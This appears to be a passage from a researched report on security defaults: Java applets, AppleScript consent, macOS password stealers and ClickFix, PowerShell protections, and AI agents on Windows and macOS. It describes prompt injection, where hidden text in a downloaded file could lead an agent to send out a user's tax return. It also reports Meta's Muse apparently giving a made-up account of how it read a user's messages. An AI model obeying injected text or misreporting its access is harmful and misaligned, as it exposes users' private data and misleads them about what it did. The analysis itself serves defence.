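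On 1 February, Oracle released Java 7 Update 13, which fixed a flaw that let unsigned applets run without the prompt. Oracle, quoted in Red Hat (2013), explained that it gave the flaw a severity score of zero because it did no damage alone, but that an attacker could combine it with another flaw to infect a user's computer without a click. In March, Oracle issued another emergency alert about Java in browsers. From January 2014, the High setting blocked unsigned applets altogether, so most users no longer decided whether to run them.

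### How browsers dropped plug-ins

Browser makers controlled whether Java could run in a page. Most used NPAPI, a plug-in interface designed in the 1990s that gave plug-ins broad access to the computer. Google began blocking most NPAPI plug-ins by default in Chrome in 2014 and removed support in September 2015. Microsoft left NPAPI out of Edge, and Mozilla dropped it in March 2017 for everything except Flash, Adobe's player for video and animation. Safari followed in 2018, and Apple's *macOS Mojave 10.14 Release Notes* warned that users would not be able to turn the old plug-ins back on, except for Flash.

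Oracle stopped including the Java plug-in in new versions of Java in September 2018, three years after Chrome dropped support for it. Oracle had patched the January 2013 flaw within days of the public warning, but it took longer to remove the plug-in because its customers had built software on applets and would have blamed Oracle for breaking it. Google had few such customers, and it had other reasons to remove plug-ins, which caused crashes and did not work on phones. By then, web pages could also play video and run complex programs without plug-ins.

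### AppleScript and Apple events

Apple introduced AppleScript, a language for automating a Mac, in 1993. A script can get today's messages from Mail or make Finder, the Mac's file manager, rename a folder of photographs. It does this with Apple events, which are messages between applications. For 25 years, most applications could send them without the user's approval. This made every application that accepted them a potential confused deputy, because a program without access to some data could request it from one that had access.

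Since Mojave, released in September 2018, macOS has asked for the user's approval the first time one application tries to control another. It saves the answer for that pair of applications, as Scripting OS X's *Avoiding AppleScript Security and Privacy Requests* (2020) explains, and after a refusal, later attempts fail without another prompt. These approvals are part of Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), a wider system that also guards things like the camera and the user's contacts.

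Developers complained before Mojave was released. A script that controlled five applications could set off five prompts, even if the user had written it. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy + Scripting = Problems* (2018) defends prompting for users' own scripts, because macOS has no reliable way to tell who owns a script. The developer Mark Munz called the change a great idea with "horrible execution" in comments that Tsai (2018) collected in *Apple Event Sandboxing in macOS Mojave Lacks Essential APIs*. Felix Schwarz, quoted in Six Colors' *A looming Mac automation apocalypse?*, wanted Apple to introduce such changes behind a switch and work out the problems with developers first.

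Apple's rule applies to pairs of applications rather than to individual scripts. Someone who lets Terminal, the Mac's program for typed commands, control Finder for one harmless script also lets every later script run from Terminal control Finder. The prompt names the two applications but does not show what the script will do.

### Password stealers on the Mac

Since late 2025, Microsoft has seen criminals use AppleScript in several campaigns to steal passwords and cryptocurrency from Mac users. Many of these campaigns begin with a trick called ClickFix, in which a web page tells visitors to fix a problem by pasting a command into Terminal. The Eclectic Light Company's *How XProtect is hunting scripts* (2026) describes criminals planting such instructions in ChatGPT conversations in late 2025 and in articles on the publishing site Medium early the next year. The command downloads the malware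 while avoiding quarantine, Apple's counterpart to the Mark of the Web, so macOS skips its usual checks on the file.

The malware then needs the user's login password, which unlocks the Mac's store of saved passwords. AppleScript can display a dialog box with any text, and Apple's consent rule does not apply because the script is not controlling another application. One malware family, MacSync, uses a dialog with a genuine macOS icon and no cancel button. It reads "Please enter password for continue" and reappears until the victim types the right password, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MacSync Stealer Campaign Impacting U.S. SLTT macOS Users*.

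ClickLock, a stealer found in 2026, puts more pressure on people who refuse by repeatedly closing Finder, web browsers and other essential programs for up to 83 hours. SC Media's *New macOS stealer uses social engineering and coercion* (2026) reports at least 100 victims in 33 countries over about two months. That is a small number, but it covers only one of several families.

A North Korean group that Microsoft calls Sapphire Sleet sent its targets a script disguised as a Zoom update. The file opened in Script Editor, Apple's program for writing and running scripts, with reassuring instructions at the top and the harmful commands thousands of blank lines below. Once the victim ran the script, the malware used Finder's access to protected files to alter macOS's record of the user's approvals, so no prompt appeared. Microsoft points out that persuading people to run a script themselves lets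 attackers work outside TCC and several other Mac protections. Apple has since updated macOS to detect and block malware from this campaign.

### Apple's newer protections

Apple began checking the contents of AppleScripts on 4 November 2025, when it added two rules to XProtect, its built-in malware scanner. By February 2026 there were 14. Criminals quickly reworded their scripts to avoid the rules, so Apple added a more general protection in macOS 26.4, released in March. Terminal now warns people who paste a command from a browser, a mail program or another common source of scams.

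To limit warning fatigue, macOS shows this warning only to users who have not opened Terminal for more than 30 days and have no common programming tools installed. Apple's *Terminal and script protections* explains that the warning appears regardless of what the command contains, and that separate checks look for known malware. The user can still choose Paste Anyway.

Within weeks, criminals were using Script Editor to avoid the warning. *ClickFix technique uses Script Editor instead of Terminal on macOS* (Xhaflaire, 2026) describes a web page that imitated Apple's and offered to free up disk space. Its Execute button opened Script Editor with the malicious script already filled in, so the victim no longer had to paste anything. The browser asked permission to open Script Editor, and macOS 26.4 added a warning about an unidentified developer, but users could accept both. Xhaflaire sees this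 as a response to Apple's change, but criminals had used Script Editor before, so the change may have made an existing method more popular rather than prompted a new one.

The method was still in use in November 2026. Rogue Authority's *A fake “Error 0x0013” in Script Editor that installs Odyssey Stealer* (2026), an analysis written by Anthropic's Claude, describes a script that displays a false error message and asks the user to press Run. The script installs a stealer that checks whether the victim's password is correct and replaces their cryptocurrency wallet software with a fake. By then Apple had also begun to extend XProtect beyond its fixed definitions of known malware. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026) describes the August update that began this as XProtect's biggest change in three years. Tsai's *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (2026) describes how a test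 version of macOS 27.3 made Full Disk Access, a broader permission than control of one application, much harder to grant.

### Confining, clicking and asking

Long delays were clearly not peculiar to Microsoft. Apple took 25 years to put a prompt in front of Apple events, and JavaScript in PDFs is still on by default. The remedies differ more than the delays do:

| Remedy | Default from | What it stopped | What it left open |
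|---|---|---|---|
| Confine the program (Reader) | November 2010 | Most attempts to install malware through a flaw in Reader | Files Reader could read, and flaws in the sandbox |
| Require a click (Java) | January 2013 | Infection by an unsigned applet just from visiting a page | Users who agreed, and flaws in the prompt |
| Ask per application (macOS) | September 2018 | One application controlling another without the user's knowledge | Scripts users ran themselves, and fake password dialogs |

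Only Reader's sandbox protected people who had opened a malicious file and would have approved any prompt. To install malware, an attacker needed a second flaw, in the sandbox or in Windows, and such flaws are hard to find. Getting past Java's or Apple's prompt could take only a convincing message. Sandboxes were not always strong, as Java's had shown, and sandboxing suited Reader partly because displaying a document requires few permissions. AppleScript would be much harder to confine, since people use it to control other applications and change their files.

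## PowerShell, which shipped with restrictive defaults

Microsoft released PowerShell in November 2006, six years after ILOVEYOU, with restrictive defaults from the first version. PowerShell is both a shell (a program for controlling a computer with typed commands) and a language for writing scripts. An administrator can use it to create a thousand user accounts or list the programs running on a server in another city.

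According to Microsoft's *Heading Off Malicious Code*, PowerShell was the first language the company designed after the Trustworthy Computing memo, and Michael Howard, who wrote a standard book on secure programming, advised the team. VBScript was an obvious example to avoid. Microsoft's *Securing the Shell* blames VBScript's problems on its overly permissive way of running scripts and on most people logging on to Windows as full administrators.

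### What happens when someone opens a script

Windows did not include PowerShell at first, so malware writers could not count on finding it, as O'Reilly's *PowerShell and Security* points out. Windows 7, released in 2009, included it.

On a computer that had PowerShell, double-clicking a PowerShell script only opened it in Notepad. MCPmag's *PowerShell in Lockdown Mode* (2008) gives the example of a dangerous script that arrives by e-mail. If the script had been written in VBScript, double-clicking it would have run it.

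A user who got past Notepad then met the execution policy, a setting that determines which script files PowerShell will run:

| Policy | Script files that PowerShell runs |
|---|---|
| Restricted | None |
| AllSigned | Those with a signature from a publisher the user trusts |
| RemoteSigned | Any from the computer itself, but files from the internet only with a trusted signature |
| Unrestricted | All, with a warning for files from the internet |

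PowerShell's default execution policy on ordinary Windows computers is Restricted, which allows typed commands but no script files. Windows Server now defaults to RemoteSigned, which depends on the Mark of the Web to identify files from the internet. On Macs and Linux computers the policy is always Unrestricted, according to Microsoft's reference page.

Microsoft expected people who used PowerShell to switch from Restricted to a looser policy. When some customers asked why installing Exchange, Microsoft's mail server, loosened the policy to RemoteSigned, the company's *Building on PowerShell* (2010) replied that Restricted was meant for people who never used PowerShell. Many home users had never used VBScript either, but e-mailed viruses had still infected their computers through Windows Script Host.

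These defaults caused Microsoft much less trouble in 2006 than similar ones would have caused for macros or VBScript, because nobody had yet built a business system on PowerShell that they could break. They did annoy people who wrote scripts. In 2009, version 2 added a "Run with PowerShell" command to the right-click menu for scripts and a way to set the execution policy for a single session.

### Why the execution policy is not a security boundary

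Microsoft defines a security boundary as a limit that it promises to defend, so it treats a way across one as a vulnerability and patches it. PowerShell's execution policy is not a security boundary. Lee Holmes, a developer on the PowerShell team, explained why in Microsoft's *PowerShell’s Security Guiding Principles* (2008).

Holmes explained that the AllSigned policy is meant to stop attackers from running scripts that the user has not approved. Many administrators thought it would stop employees from running unapproved scripts, but users can type a script's commands by hand, paste them into the PowerShell window, or start PowerShell with a different policy, because Windows gives people full control over the programs they run. Holmes compared the policy to a seatbelt, which is best left on but can always be taken off by the wearer.

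The policy also does not restrict malware that is already running, which can start PowerShell with the policy switched off. Holmes did not consider this a bug, because the malware already had all of the user's authority and could have done the damage without PowerShell. He took the same view of a malicious script that the user's policy had allowed to run, even one that altered PowerShell to send everything the user did to a secret server.

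Holmes (2009) wrote in *Why So Secure?* that the PowerShell team was concerned about attackers using PowerShell to get into a computer, not about their using it after getting in some other way. Readers had objected that a double-clicked VBScript file could start PowerShell anyway, and Holmes answered that this was a weakness in VBScript.

He is right that PowerShell gives an intruder no permission that the user lacks, but he leaves out that it also saves the intruder a good deal of work.

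### What the defaults prevented

No PowerShell script has spread by e-mail on anything like the scale of ILOVEYOU. Virus writers produced demonstrations, one of which became known as the "PowerShell Worm". Microsoft objected to the name because the program exploited no vulnerability and could not spread automatically. It could not infect anything until the user had turned off PowerShell's protections, which took a fairly complex series of steps.

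The defaults were not the only obstacle to spreading PowerShell scripts by e-mail. Outlook had blocked scripts in e-mail since 2001, and few home computers had PowerShell before Windows 7. The files criminals sent instead are better evidence that the defaults mattered. Expel's figures showed that by 2022 criminals were starting ransomware attacks with zipped JavaScript files. The victims' computers also had PowerShell, a more capable language, but criminals chose the type of file that Windows ran when someone double-clicked it. Windows opened PowerShell files in Notepad.

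### A tool the intruder does not have to bring

In 2010 Microsoft's team wrote that, to an attacker, a computer whose owner had never used PowerShell was the same as a computer without it. This was true only for attackers who needed someone to open a PowerShell file. An intruder who can already run one command, through an Office macro for example, can start PowerShell even if the owner has never used it.

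PowerShell is useful to intruders partly because every current Windows computer has it. Microsoft has signed it, so software that blocks unknown programs lets it run. Administrators use it routinely, which makes an intruder's commands harder to pick out. It can also download a program and run it in memory without saving a file, so an antivirus product that examines only files on the disk doesn't detect the program.

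Security specialists call the use of tools already on the victim's computer "living off the land". Built-in tools appeared in 84% of the high-severity incidents that the security company Bitdefender examined, according to The Hacker News' *Threat Actors Don’t Want Better Attacks. They Want Repeatable Ones* (2026). That figure covers every built-in tool, so PowerShell's own share is lower. Removing the tools might not have stopped the attacks, since intruders could have brought their own, at a greater risk of detection. Attackers can also use tools that don't come with Windows. Microsoft (2026) describes malware that used AI agents it found on developers' computers to search for passwords and keys.

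### Scanning, logging and a restricted language

Microsoft's later protections deal with what PowerShell does once it is running. The most important is the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI), which was introduced with Windows 10 in July 2015.

Attackers disguise scripts by scrambling the text so that antivirus programs don't recognise it. But PowerShell cannot run scrambled text, so the script has to restore the original commands first. With AMSI, PowerShell passes the restored text to the antivirus program just before running it, and stops if the program identifies it as malicious. This works for typed commands and for scripts that exist only in memory. Windows Script Host also uses AMSI, and Microsoft extended it to Office macros in 2018.

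AMSI has two weaknesses. The antivirus program must still recognise the script as malicious, and the scan request comes from the same running copy of PowerShell that the attacker is using. Researchers soon found ways to disable the scan from inside that copy, which fits Holmes's principle that whoever controls a program can interfere with its checks. Antivirus companies responded by detecting the known methods, but new ones continue to appear.

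PowerShell can log the text of every script it runs, including any code the script unscrambles during execution, so investigators can later reconstruct what an intruder did. By default it logs only scripts containing certain suspicious terms, and administrators have to turn on full logging.

Constrained Language Mode keeps PowerShell's ordinary commands but blocks most of its access to the underlying functions of Windows, which malware usually needs. PowerShell switches to this mode when an organisation enforces a list of allowed programs and scripts. Microsoft treats App Control for Business, its current system for enforcing such lists, as a security feature that it will patch. It never treated the execution policy that way. Few home users could draw up such a list, so Windows 11 offers them Smart App Control, which checks whether code is trustworthy before Windows loads it. text/plain's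 *Smart App Control* (2026) explains that it covers scripts and program components, whereas an older Windows check covers only the program the user opens. Until April 2026, anyone who turned Smart App Control off could not turn it on again, which discouraged people from trying it.

For years an intruder could avoid many of these protections by running PowerShell 2.0, which had no AMSI, no full logging and no Constrained Language Mode. This required an old Windows component that many newer computers lacked. PowerShell had started with safe defaults, but by then Microsoft had existing customers to protect, as it did with Office, so it kept version 2.0 alongside the current one to run their old scripts. Microsoft deprecated version 2.0 in 2017 and began removing it from Windows 11 in August 2025, ten years after introducing AMSI.

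### ClickFix on Windows

ClickFix, the trick that criminals have used to get Mac users to paste commands into Terminal, began on Windows. The Eclectic Light Company dates the first attacks there to early 2024. They usually go like this:

1. A web page displays a false error message, or a false test to prove that the visitor is human.
2. The page puts a command on the visitor's clipboard, where copied text is kept.
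3. Instructions on the page tell the visitor to open a Windows box for running commands, paste, and press Enter.
4. The command starts PowerShell or another built-in tool, which downloads malware and runs it.

PowerShell's defaults don't prevent this attack, because they govern what happens when someone opens a script file, and the visitor pastes a command instead. Outlook has no attachment to block, and Windows has no script file to label. Holmes's 2008 article had listed the user's own input among the things PowerShell trusts, and pasting among the ways to get round the execution policy. He argued that the policy left users free to run whatever they chose. Sixteen years later, criminals were persuading ordinary people to use that freedom to run the criminals' commands. The visitor reads a stranger's instructions and uses their own authority to carry them out, much as an AI agent does after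 a prompt injection.

### How common ClickFix is

The highest figure comes from the *Digital Defense Report* (Microsoft, 2025). Attackers got in through ClickFix in 47% of the attacks reported by Defender Experts, a service that monitors customers' systems and alerts them to intrusions. Phishing accounted for 35%, and software vulnerabilities for 1%.

In the same report, the team that Microsoft sends to investigate serious breaches traced 28% of them to phishing and social engineering of every kind, and 18% to unpatched systems exposed to the web. The monitoring service's figure therefore does not mean that nearly half of all intrusions begin with ClickFix. The service probably sees many attacks that go no further than an individual employee's computer, while the investigators see the ones that did.

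Other counts vary as widely. ESET measured a rise in ClickFix of more than 500% in the first half of 2025, which put it second to phishing, according to Help Net Security's *Apple counters ClickFix attacks with macOS Terminal warning*. ReliaQuest (2026), a security company, found that ClickFix caused the largest share of its malware incidents between December 2025 and February 2026. An analysis covered by SecurityBrief UK, apparently of the following three months, attributes 14.9% of initial access activity to ClickFix. Cisco Talos (2026) found that phishing was the main way in and appeared in over half of the cases it handled in the second quarter of 2026. Some of those cases may also involve ClickFix, because a phishing e-mail can lead to a ClickFix page.

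ClickFix is one of the main ways attackers get into Windows computers, but these figures cannot show whether it has grown since 2025, because each source counts something different. The summary of Microsoft's next annual report, Microsoft (2026), lists it among the techniques that remain effective.

### What Microsoft and Apple have done about pasting

Windows Terminal, the newer program for typed commands, already had a relevant warning when ClickFix appeared. It asks for confirmation when someone pastes text that includes a line break, since the break could run the command at once. *Attack Techniques* (text/plain, 2024) observes that this helps only people who have some idea that they might be under attack. A visitor who trusts the web page will press Enter.

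Most of Microsoft's advice since then has been for organisations. In August 2025, Microsoft (2025) suggested teaching employees to recognise the trick. It also suggested disabling the Run dialog, the small Windows box that most early attacks used, for employees who did not need it. The *Digital Defense Report* added PowerShell logging, Constrained Language Mode and monitoring for commands that start just after someone has used the clipboard. These protections are optional, and home users are unlikely to hear of them.

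By February 2026, one large campaign had stopped using the Run dialog and was sending victims to Windows Terminal (The Hacker News, 2026). Disabling only the Run dialog would not have protected a company against it. On 1 September, TechRadar's *New ClickFix campaign can deploy powerful multi-stage malware directly through Windows Terminal* covered another Microsoft warning, about hacked websites that showed visitors a fake test from the internet company Cloudflare. The podcast network TWiT argues that Microsoft should build safeguards for pasted commands into Windows because the people most at risk rarely know of or install separate security tools, which is the usual argument for changing a default.

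Apple changed a default in March 2026, when it added a warning to macOS about pasting commands into Terminal. The Eclectic Light Company dates the first reports of ClickFix on Macs to less than four months earlier. MacRumors' *macOS 26.4 Introduces New Security Feature for Terminal Commands* (2026) reports that the alert is headed "Possible malware, Paste blocked", but the user can still choose to paste. A second, stricter protection covers commands pasted into any terminal program. macOS follows the other programs that the command starts, checks the internet addresses they contact against a list of dangerous sites, and blocks the command if it finds a match. Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* describes no Paste Anyway button for this alert, only a way to report a mistake.

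Apple could act quickly partly because the milder warning doesn't apply to people who use Terminal regularly. Microsoft could presumably make a similar exception on Windows, where most people never type a command either.

Apple says attackers turned to persuasion as its protections against malware became more effective. Apple has an interest in saying this, but something similar may have happened on Windows, where ClickFix appeared about 18 months after Microsoft began to block macros in files from the internet. The block can explain only part of the change, because criminals tried disc images, shortcuts and OneNote files in between, and they had been persuading people to click past Office's warnings since 2014.

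## The defaults Microsoft and Apple have set for AI agents

PowerShell had restrictive defaults from its first version, and Microsoft has set similar defaults for the agent it built for Windows. It had first planned permissive defaults for Recall, a feature that records what appears on the screen. Apple's difficulty has been with other companies' agents, which can reach nearly everything on a Mac if the user gives them permission.

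### Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, a new class of laptops. Recall takes a picture of the screen every few seconds and makes the text in the pictures searchable, so people can find a recipe or a message they remember seeing. It takes no action on what it records, so it is not an AI agent, but it has access to almost everything a person does on a computer. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default when the laptops went on sale on 18 June.

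Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft researcher, examined an early copy of Recall and found that it kept the text it captured in an ordinary database file, which other programs running under the user's account could read. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a tool that copied the database's contents. An attacker would still have needed to get a program onto the computer, but password-stealing malware was already common, and Recall would have given it access to months of messages and web pages.

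On 7 June, 18 days after the announcement, Microsoft said Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on during setup. It also promised to encrypt the database and to open it only after the user had signed in again with a face, fingerprint or PIN. A week later it dropped Recall from the launch. Windows Insiders, volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows, received it that November, and the general release followed in April 2025.

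Ordinary users therefore never had the version of Recall that was on by default, so there is no delay to count. However, a person who turns Recall on also decides for everyone who messages them that Recall can capture those messages. In May 2025 the messaging program Signal began blocking Recall's screenshots of its window by default, using a Windows function meant for copy-protected video.

### Copilot Actions

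Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant, and Copilot Actions is an agent that clicks, types and scrolls in other programs to do tasks such as organising files or sending e-mail. Microsoft announced in *Securing AI agents on Windows* (16 October 2025) that Copilot Actions would be off by default. Windows Insiders began to receive it a month later.

To use Copilot Actions, an administrator must first turn on a Windows setting called "Experimental agentic features", which then applies to everyone who uses the computer. In a company, the IT department normally makes this decision. On a family computer, whoever has the administrator account decides for the others, who may not know that anything has changed.

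The setting does three things:

- It lets Windows create an agent account, separate from the user's own, so that Windows can distinguish the agent's actions from the user's and give the two different permissions.
- It creates an agent workspace, a second desktop where the agent works while the user does something else.
- It lets agents request files in six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos.

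Windows treats the agent much like a second user. In early versions, trying to shut down the PC during a Copilot Actions conversation could trigger a warning that someone else was still using it. Microsoft compares sharing files with an agent to sharing them with family or coworkers on the same machine.

A separate account solves part of the confused deputy problem. The agent has only that account's permissions, so a stranger's text cannot get it to use the rest of the user's permissions. The problem remains inside the six folders. Files from strangers usually arrive in Downloads, and many people keep their own papers in Documents, so hidden text in a downloaded PDF could still get the agent to open a tax return. The agent can also use any program installed for all users. That normally includes a web browser, which the agent could use to send the tax return to someone else.

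Microsoft built the workspace on what it calls recognised security boundaries and has promised to defend them. It never made that promise for PowerShell's execution policy. Microsoft chose a separate Windows session over a full virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) because a session uses less memory and processing power.

Agents that integrate with Windows must also have a signature from a trusted source, which lets Microsoft block a maker whose agents behave badly. ActiveX controls had signatures too. A signature helps against a hostile agent, but not against hidden text in a document, because the agent that reads the text is genuine.

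### Microsoft's warning and the six folders

In its October announcement, before anyone outside the company had the feature, Microsoft warned that cross-prompt injection could let a document make its software install malware. It repeated the warning on its support page. By contrast, it had called Concept a "prank macro". Microsoft recommends that people read about the risks before they turn the setting on, but the warning uses the terms "UI elements" and "data exfiltration", and a person who needs it may not know either one.

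Microsoft has been less definite about how often the agent must ask for approval. Its support page lists a goal that users approve every request for their data and every action, but in the October announcement Microsoft wrote only that Copilot Actions "may request" approval when a task involves sensitive actions or important decisions.

Microsoft soon changed how agents could access the six folders. Originally, once someone turned on the main setting, an agent could read and change files in these folders and needed further authorisation only for files elsewhere. This was hard to reconcile with a principle in the same announcement, that an agent would get access only to what the user had explicitly allowed. By 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after Insiders began to receive Copilot Actions, newer test versions of Windows required consent by default before an agent could access files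 in the folders. Users could grant access permanently, decide each time, or refuse permanently.

That changed the default, although only for testers. Each agent has its own setting, but Microsoft describes the choice as covering all six folders together, so someone who wants an agent to sort holiday photographs must also give it access to Documents. Whatever the setting, an agent account can open any folder that every signed-in user of the computer can open.

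The latest revision listed on Microsoft's support page is also from 5 December 2025. The main setting was then off by default and still in preview, and Microsoft planned to add finer controls before a general release. Microsoft may have changed the default during 2026.

The main setting also covers less than its name suggests. It has no AI capabilities of its own, and Microsoft calls it a security feature for agents such as Copilot Actions. Turning it off stops Windows from creating agent accounts and workspaces, but anyone can still install an agent such as Claude Code, which runs with the user's own authority. A cautious person who leaves the setting off and installs another company's agent could therefore have less protection than someone who turns it on and uses Copilot Actions.

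### The dispute over Muse

On the Mac, the argument has centred on Full Disk Access, a permission that Apple introduced in 2018. An application with this permission can read files that macOS otherwise protects, including the user's mail, messages and browsing history. Backup programs need it to copy everything.

In late September 2026, Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.* magazine, reported that Meta's personal agent, Muse, had read his private messages without permission. Aten said he had declined to connect Muse to Apple's Messages app but later found the connection turned on in the settings. Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, tried to reconstruct the events and found Aten's account confusing.

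Meta denied that Muse had read messages without permission. Andy Stone, its vice-president of communications, said that Muse could read messages only if the user had turned on both Full Disk Access and Muse's Messages connector. 凤凰网's *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that David Singleton, an executive in Meta's AI division, gave a more technical explanation. According to Singleton, Muse keeps its Messages options greyed out until the user grants Full Disk Access in the Mac's settings, after which the program restarts. He added that even a bug in Muse could not get past the Mac's protection. Aten maintained that Full Disk Access was off when Muse read the messages.

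Two developers tested whether Aten's account was possible. *Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026) describes adding code to another Mac program, which like Muse runs outside a sandbox, to read the file where Messages keeps conversations. macOS blocked the attempt. Reece then tried to reach the file through Terminal, in case Muse had used a second program that already had Full Disk Access, making that program a confused deputy. The consent prompt Apple added in 2018 appeared, and Reece thinks Aten would have noticed it. Jeff Johnson recorded what happens when someone first opens Muse on a clean copy of macOS, and concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point, because the only alternative was an unknown flaw in macOS.

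That is the most likely explanation. Heer reads Aten's follow-up article as suggesting that Aten turned the permission on and later off, though Aten does not say so outright. But the tests concern the Mac's protection and do not explain why Muse's own connector was on after Aten had declined it. When Aten asked Muse how it had seen the messages, it replied that it had read his notifications. Reece thinks this explanation was made up.

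If Meta is right, a technology columnist gave an agent access to private conversations without remembering or understanding it. Less technical users are unlikely to do better. *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (Gruber, 2026) suggests that people have wrongly learned from using iPhones that it is safe to agree to every request. An iPhone user can grant every permission Muse requests and Muse still cannot read their e-mail or iMessages, because no iPhone permission allows it. A Mac user who does the same gives Muse access to almost the whole disk. Gruber suspects that many Mac users who did this have complained to Apple, but he had no figures and asked Apple Store staff to contact him.

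### Apple's statement of 2 October

Apple responded within days, telling developers in a notice on 2 October that some of them were using Full Disk Access in ways that exposed everything on a Mac without users fully understanding this. Apple said it would introduce controls so that people could grant this access only "with very explicit user action". It expected the risk to grow as AI agents became more capable.

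Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*, pointed out that the notice gave no date or details, and connected it with recent disclosures that AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic had got into other organisations' systems during security tests. Those cases may have added to the pressure, but Apple wrote about files and messages on the user's own Mac, which fits the Muse dispute better. Gruber and Heer both took the notice as a response to Muse, although Apple named no product.

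Developers had several objections. *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (Tsai, 2026) disputes Apple's claim that Full Disk Access was meant for backup programs and that others had misused it. Tsai makes Mac software, and nearly all of it needs this permission, usually because Apple provides no narrower way to do the job. SpamSieve, a junk mail filter, needs the user's mail but must request a permission that also covers iMessages and browsing history. So many harmless programs request Full Disk Access that the request no longer looks suspicious.

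Tsai also complains that macOS leaves programs to explain Full Disk Access themselves. When a program wants the user's contacts, macOS displays a standard dialog that includes the developer's reason. Full Disk Access has no such dialog, so the program has to give its own instructions for finding the right page in System Settings. Most of what users read when deciding whether to grant access therefore comes from the company that wants it. Users also cannot check afterwards which files the program opened. Tsai notes that developers had reported these problems to Apple since 2018, and that the system had hardly changed.

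### What changes in macOS 27.3

Apple put the new controls into a test version of macOS 27.3 on 16 November, about six weeks after the notice. Until then, a Mac user could also give a program "Device Control and Data Access", a single switch that let it read mail, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any other program. According to a comparison of the old and new versions quoted in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026), Apple has split the switch into one permission for assistive tools such as screen readers and another, called System & App Protection Override, for everything else that controls the Mac.

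| | macOS 27.2 | macOS 27.3, test version |
|---|---|---|
| Full Disk Access | All protected files or none | The user can choose particular folders |
| Control of other programs | All programs or none | The user can choose particular programs, such as Mail but not Messages |
| How long control lasts | Indefinitely | The user can require a new request each time |

Someone who wants to give a program the whole disk now has to do the following:

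1. Add the program to the list in System Settings. A dialog appears, and its default button is Choose Folders.
2. Click Bypass System Protections instead.
3. Click a red OK button beside each of three warnings. One says that the program may be able to browse the web as the user, including on bank and medical sites.
4. Click Turn On Full Disk Access, which has been unavailable until now, then enter a password and confirm once more.

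In macOS, the button people are most likely to press by reflex now gives the narrower permission. In Office 2007 and later versions, the reflexive click ran the macros. macOS also lists the programs that have Full Disk Access in the menu bar, and shows a notice there when one program is controlling another. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, mentions a Terminal command that apparently turns off this notice, which could be a weakness because coding agents run Terminal commands.

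Several critics were relieved. Gruber had worried that some programs would lose access they need to work, but he thought the design gave users more control. Viticci expects experienced users to click through the warnings and give their agents full access, while other people will be able to limit an agent to a few folders. That option might persuade some of these people to try an agent from a company they do not fully trust.

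The new controls answer only some of Tsai's objections. A program still cannot specify which folders it needs or check which ones the user has chosen. An agent that needs two folders therefore has to guide its user through more steps than before, and a developer tired of support requests may find it simpler to tell everyone to choose the bypass. Tsai would also like a read-only option, so that a program could search the user's mail without being able to delete it.

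Warning fatigue could also return. *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS* (Heer, 2026) gives the example of Unclack, a program that mutes the microphone while its user types. To do this, it has to monitor the keyboard, as a password stealer would. If small, familiar utilities trigger Apple's most alarming dialogs, people may take those dialogs less seriously when an agent triggers them.

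Ordinary Mac users did not yet have any of this in early December 2026. Apple released the third public test version of macOS Golden Gate 27.3 on 1 December, according to MacRumors' *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026). In November, MacRumors' *macOS 27.3 Includes an Important Security Fix* (2026) had reported that the finished version was not expected before December.

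### When the agent's maker does not own the operating system

The agents most affected by these settings come from companies that own neither Windows nor macOS, and their numbers have grown fast. On 21 October 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, October 2026). On 2 December, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Since September, it had offered them only to subscribers on more expensive plans (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, December 2026).

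Neither figure measures how many agents have broad access to a personal computer. Muse also runs on phones, where it cannot have anything like Full Disk Access, and some of its 10 million account holders may never have used it on a Mac. OpenAI's change expands who can use Dots, which is different from the number of people who use it. But Muse gained its users within weeks, so a default that takes a year to correct could affect many people.

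The operating system's maker and the agent's developer each control part of the default. On a Mac, Apple decides which files a newly installed agent can open without permission, and Meta cannot override that. Meta decides what Muse asks for, how its setup screens explain the request, and whether a connector starts on or off. On Windows, Microsoft's protections depend more on developers' cooperation. Microsoft has offered agent accounts and workspaces to other developers, but an agent that runs as an ordinary program under the user's own account does not need them. Anthropic's defaults for Claude Code therefore matter at least as much as Microsoft's.

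An operating system also has little control over accounts that a user connects online. Dots can send e-mail and make purchases through these accounts. If the user has connected a web mail account, an agent can read the messages there without opening the copies on the Mac, so Apple's new dialogs will not appear.

Apple has overruled another company's defaults before, when it disabled Java on Macs in 2013. It had no rival to Java applets, but its own assistant, Siri, competes with Muse. Siri has broad access by default, of the same kind as a program with Full Disk Access, but Viticci observes that it doesn't go through the same dialogs or appear in the list. Users of macOS 27 have to exclude any program they want to keep Siri away from. The iPhone update that Apple is testing alongside macOS 27.3 also lets Siri do more in and across Apple's apps.

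Heer does not think Apple means to protect Siri, but worries that its warnings will have that effect. Few people will click through three red warnings for another company's agent if the one already on the Mac needs none. Mac users already trust Apple with the whole operating system, which is a reasonable case for treating its agent differently. But that trust concerns what Apple itself would do with their data, and a stranger's text in an e-mail could mislead any agent that reads it, including Apple's. Regulators may also limit how far Apple can restrict other companies' agents. According to Gruber, the European Union wants Apple to let other companies' software reach messages on the iPhone under the Digital Markets Act.

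Apple's new controls apply only to new requests, so programs that already have Full Disk Access will keep it when their users install macOS 27.3. Office likewise kept running macros in files whose users had enabled them before the 2022 block. Anyone who gave Muse access to the whole disk during its first weeks will have to remember doing so, find the setting and turn it off.

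## Attacks on AI agents running on personal computers

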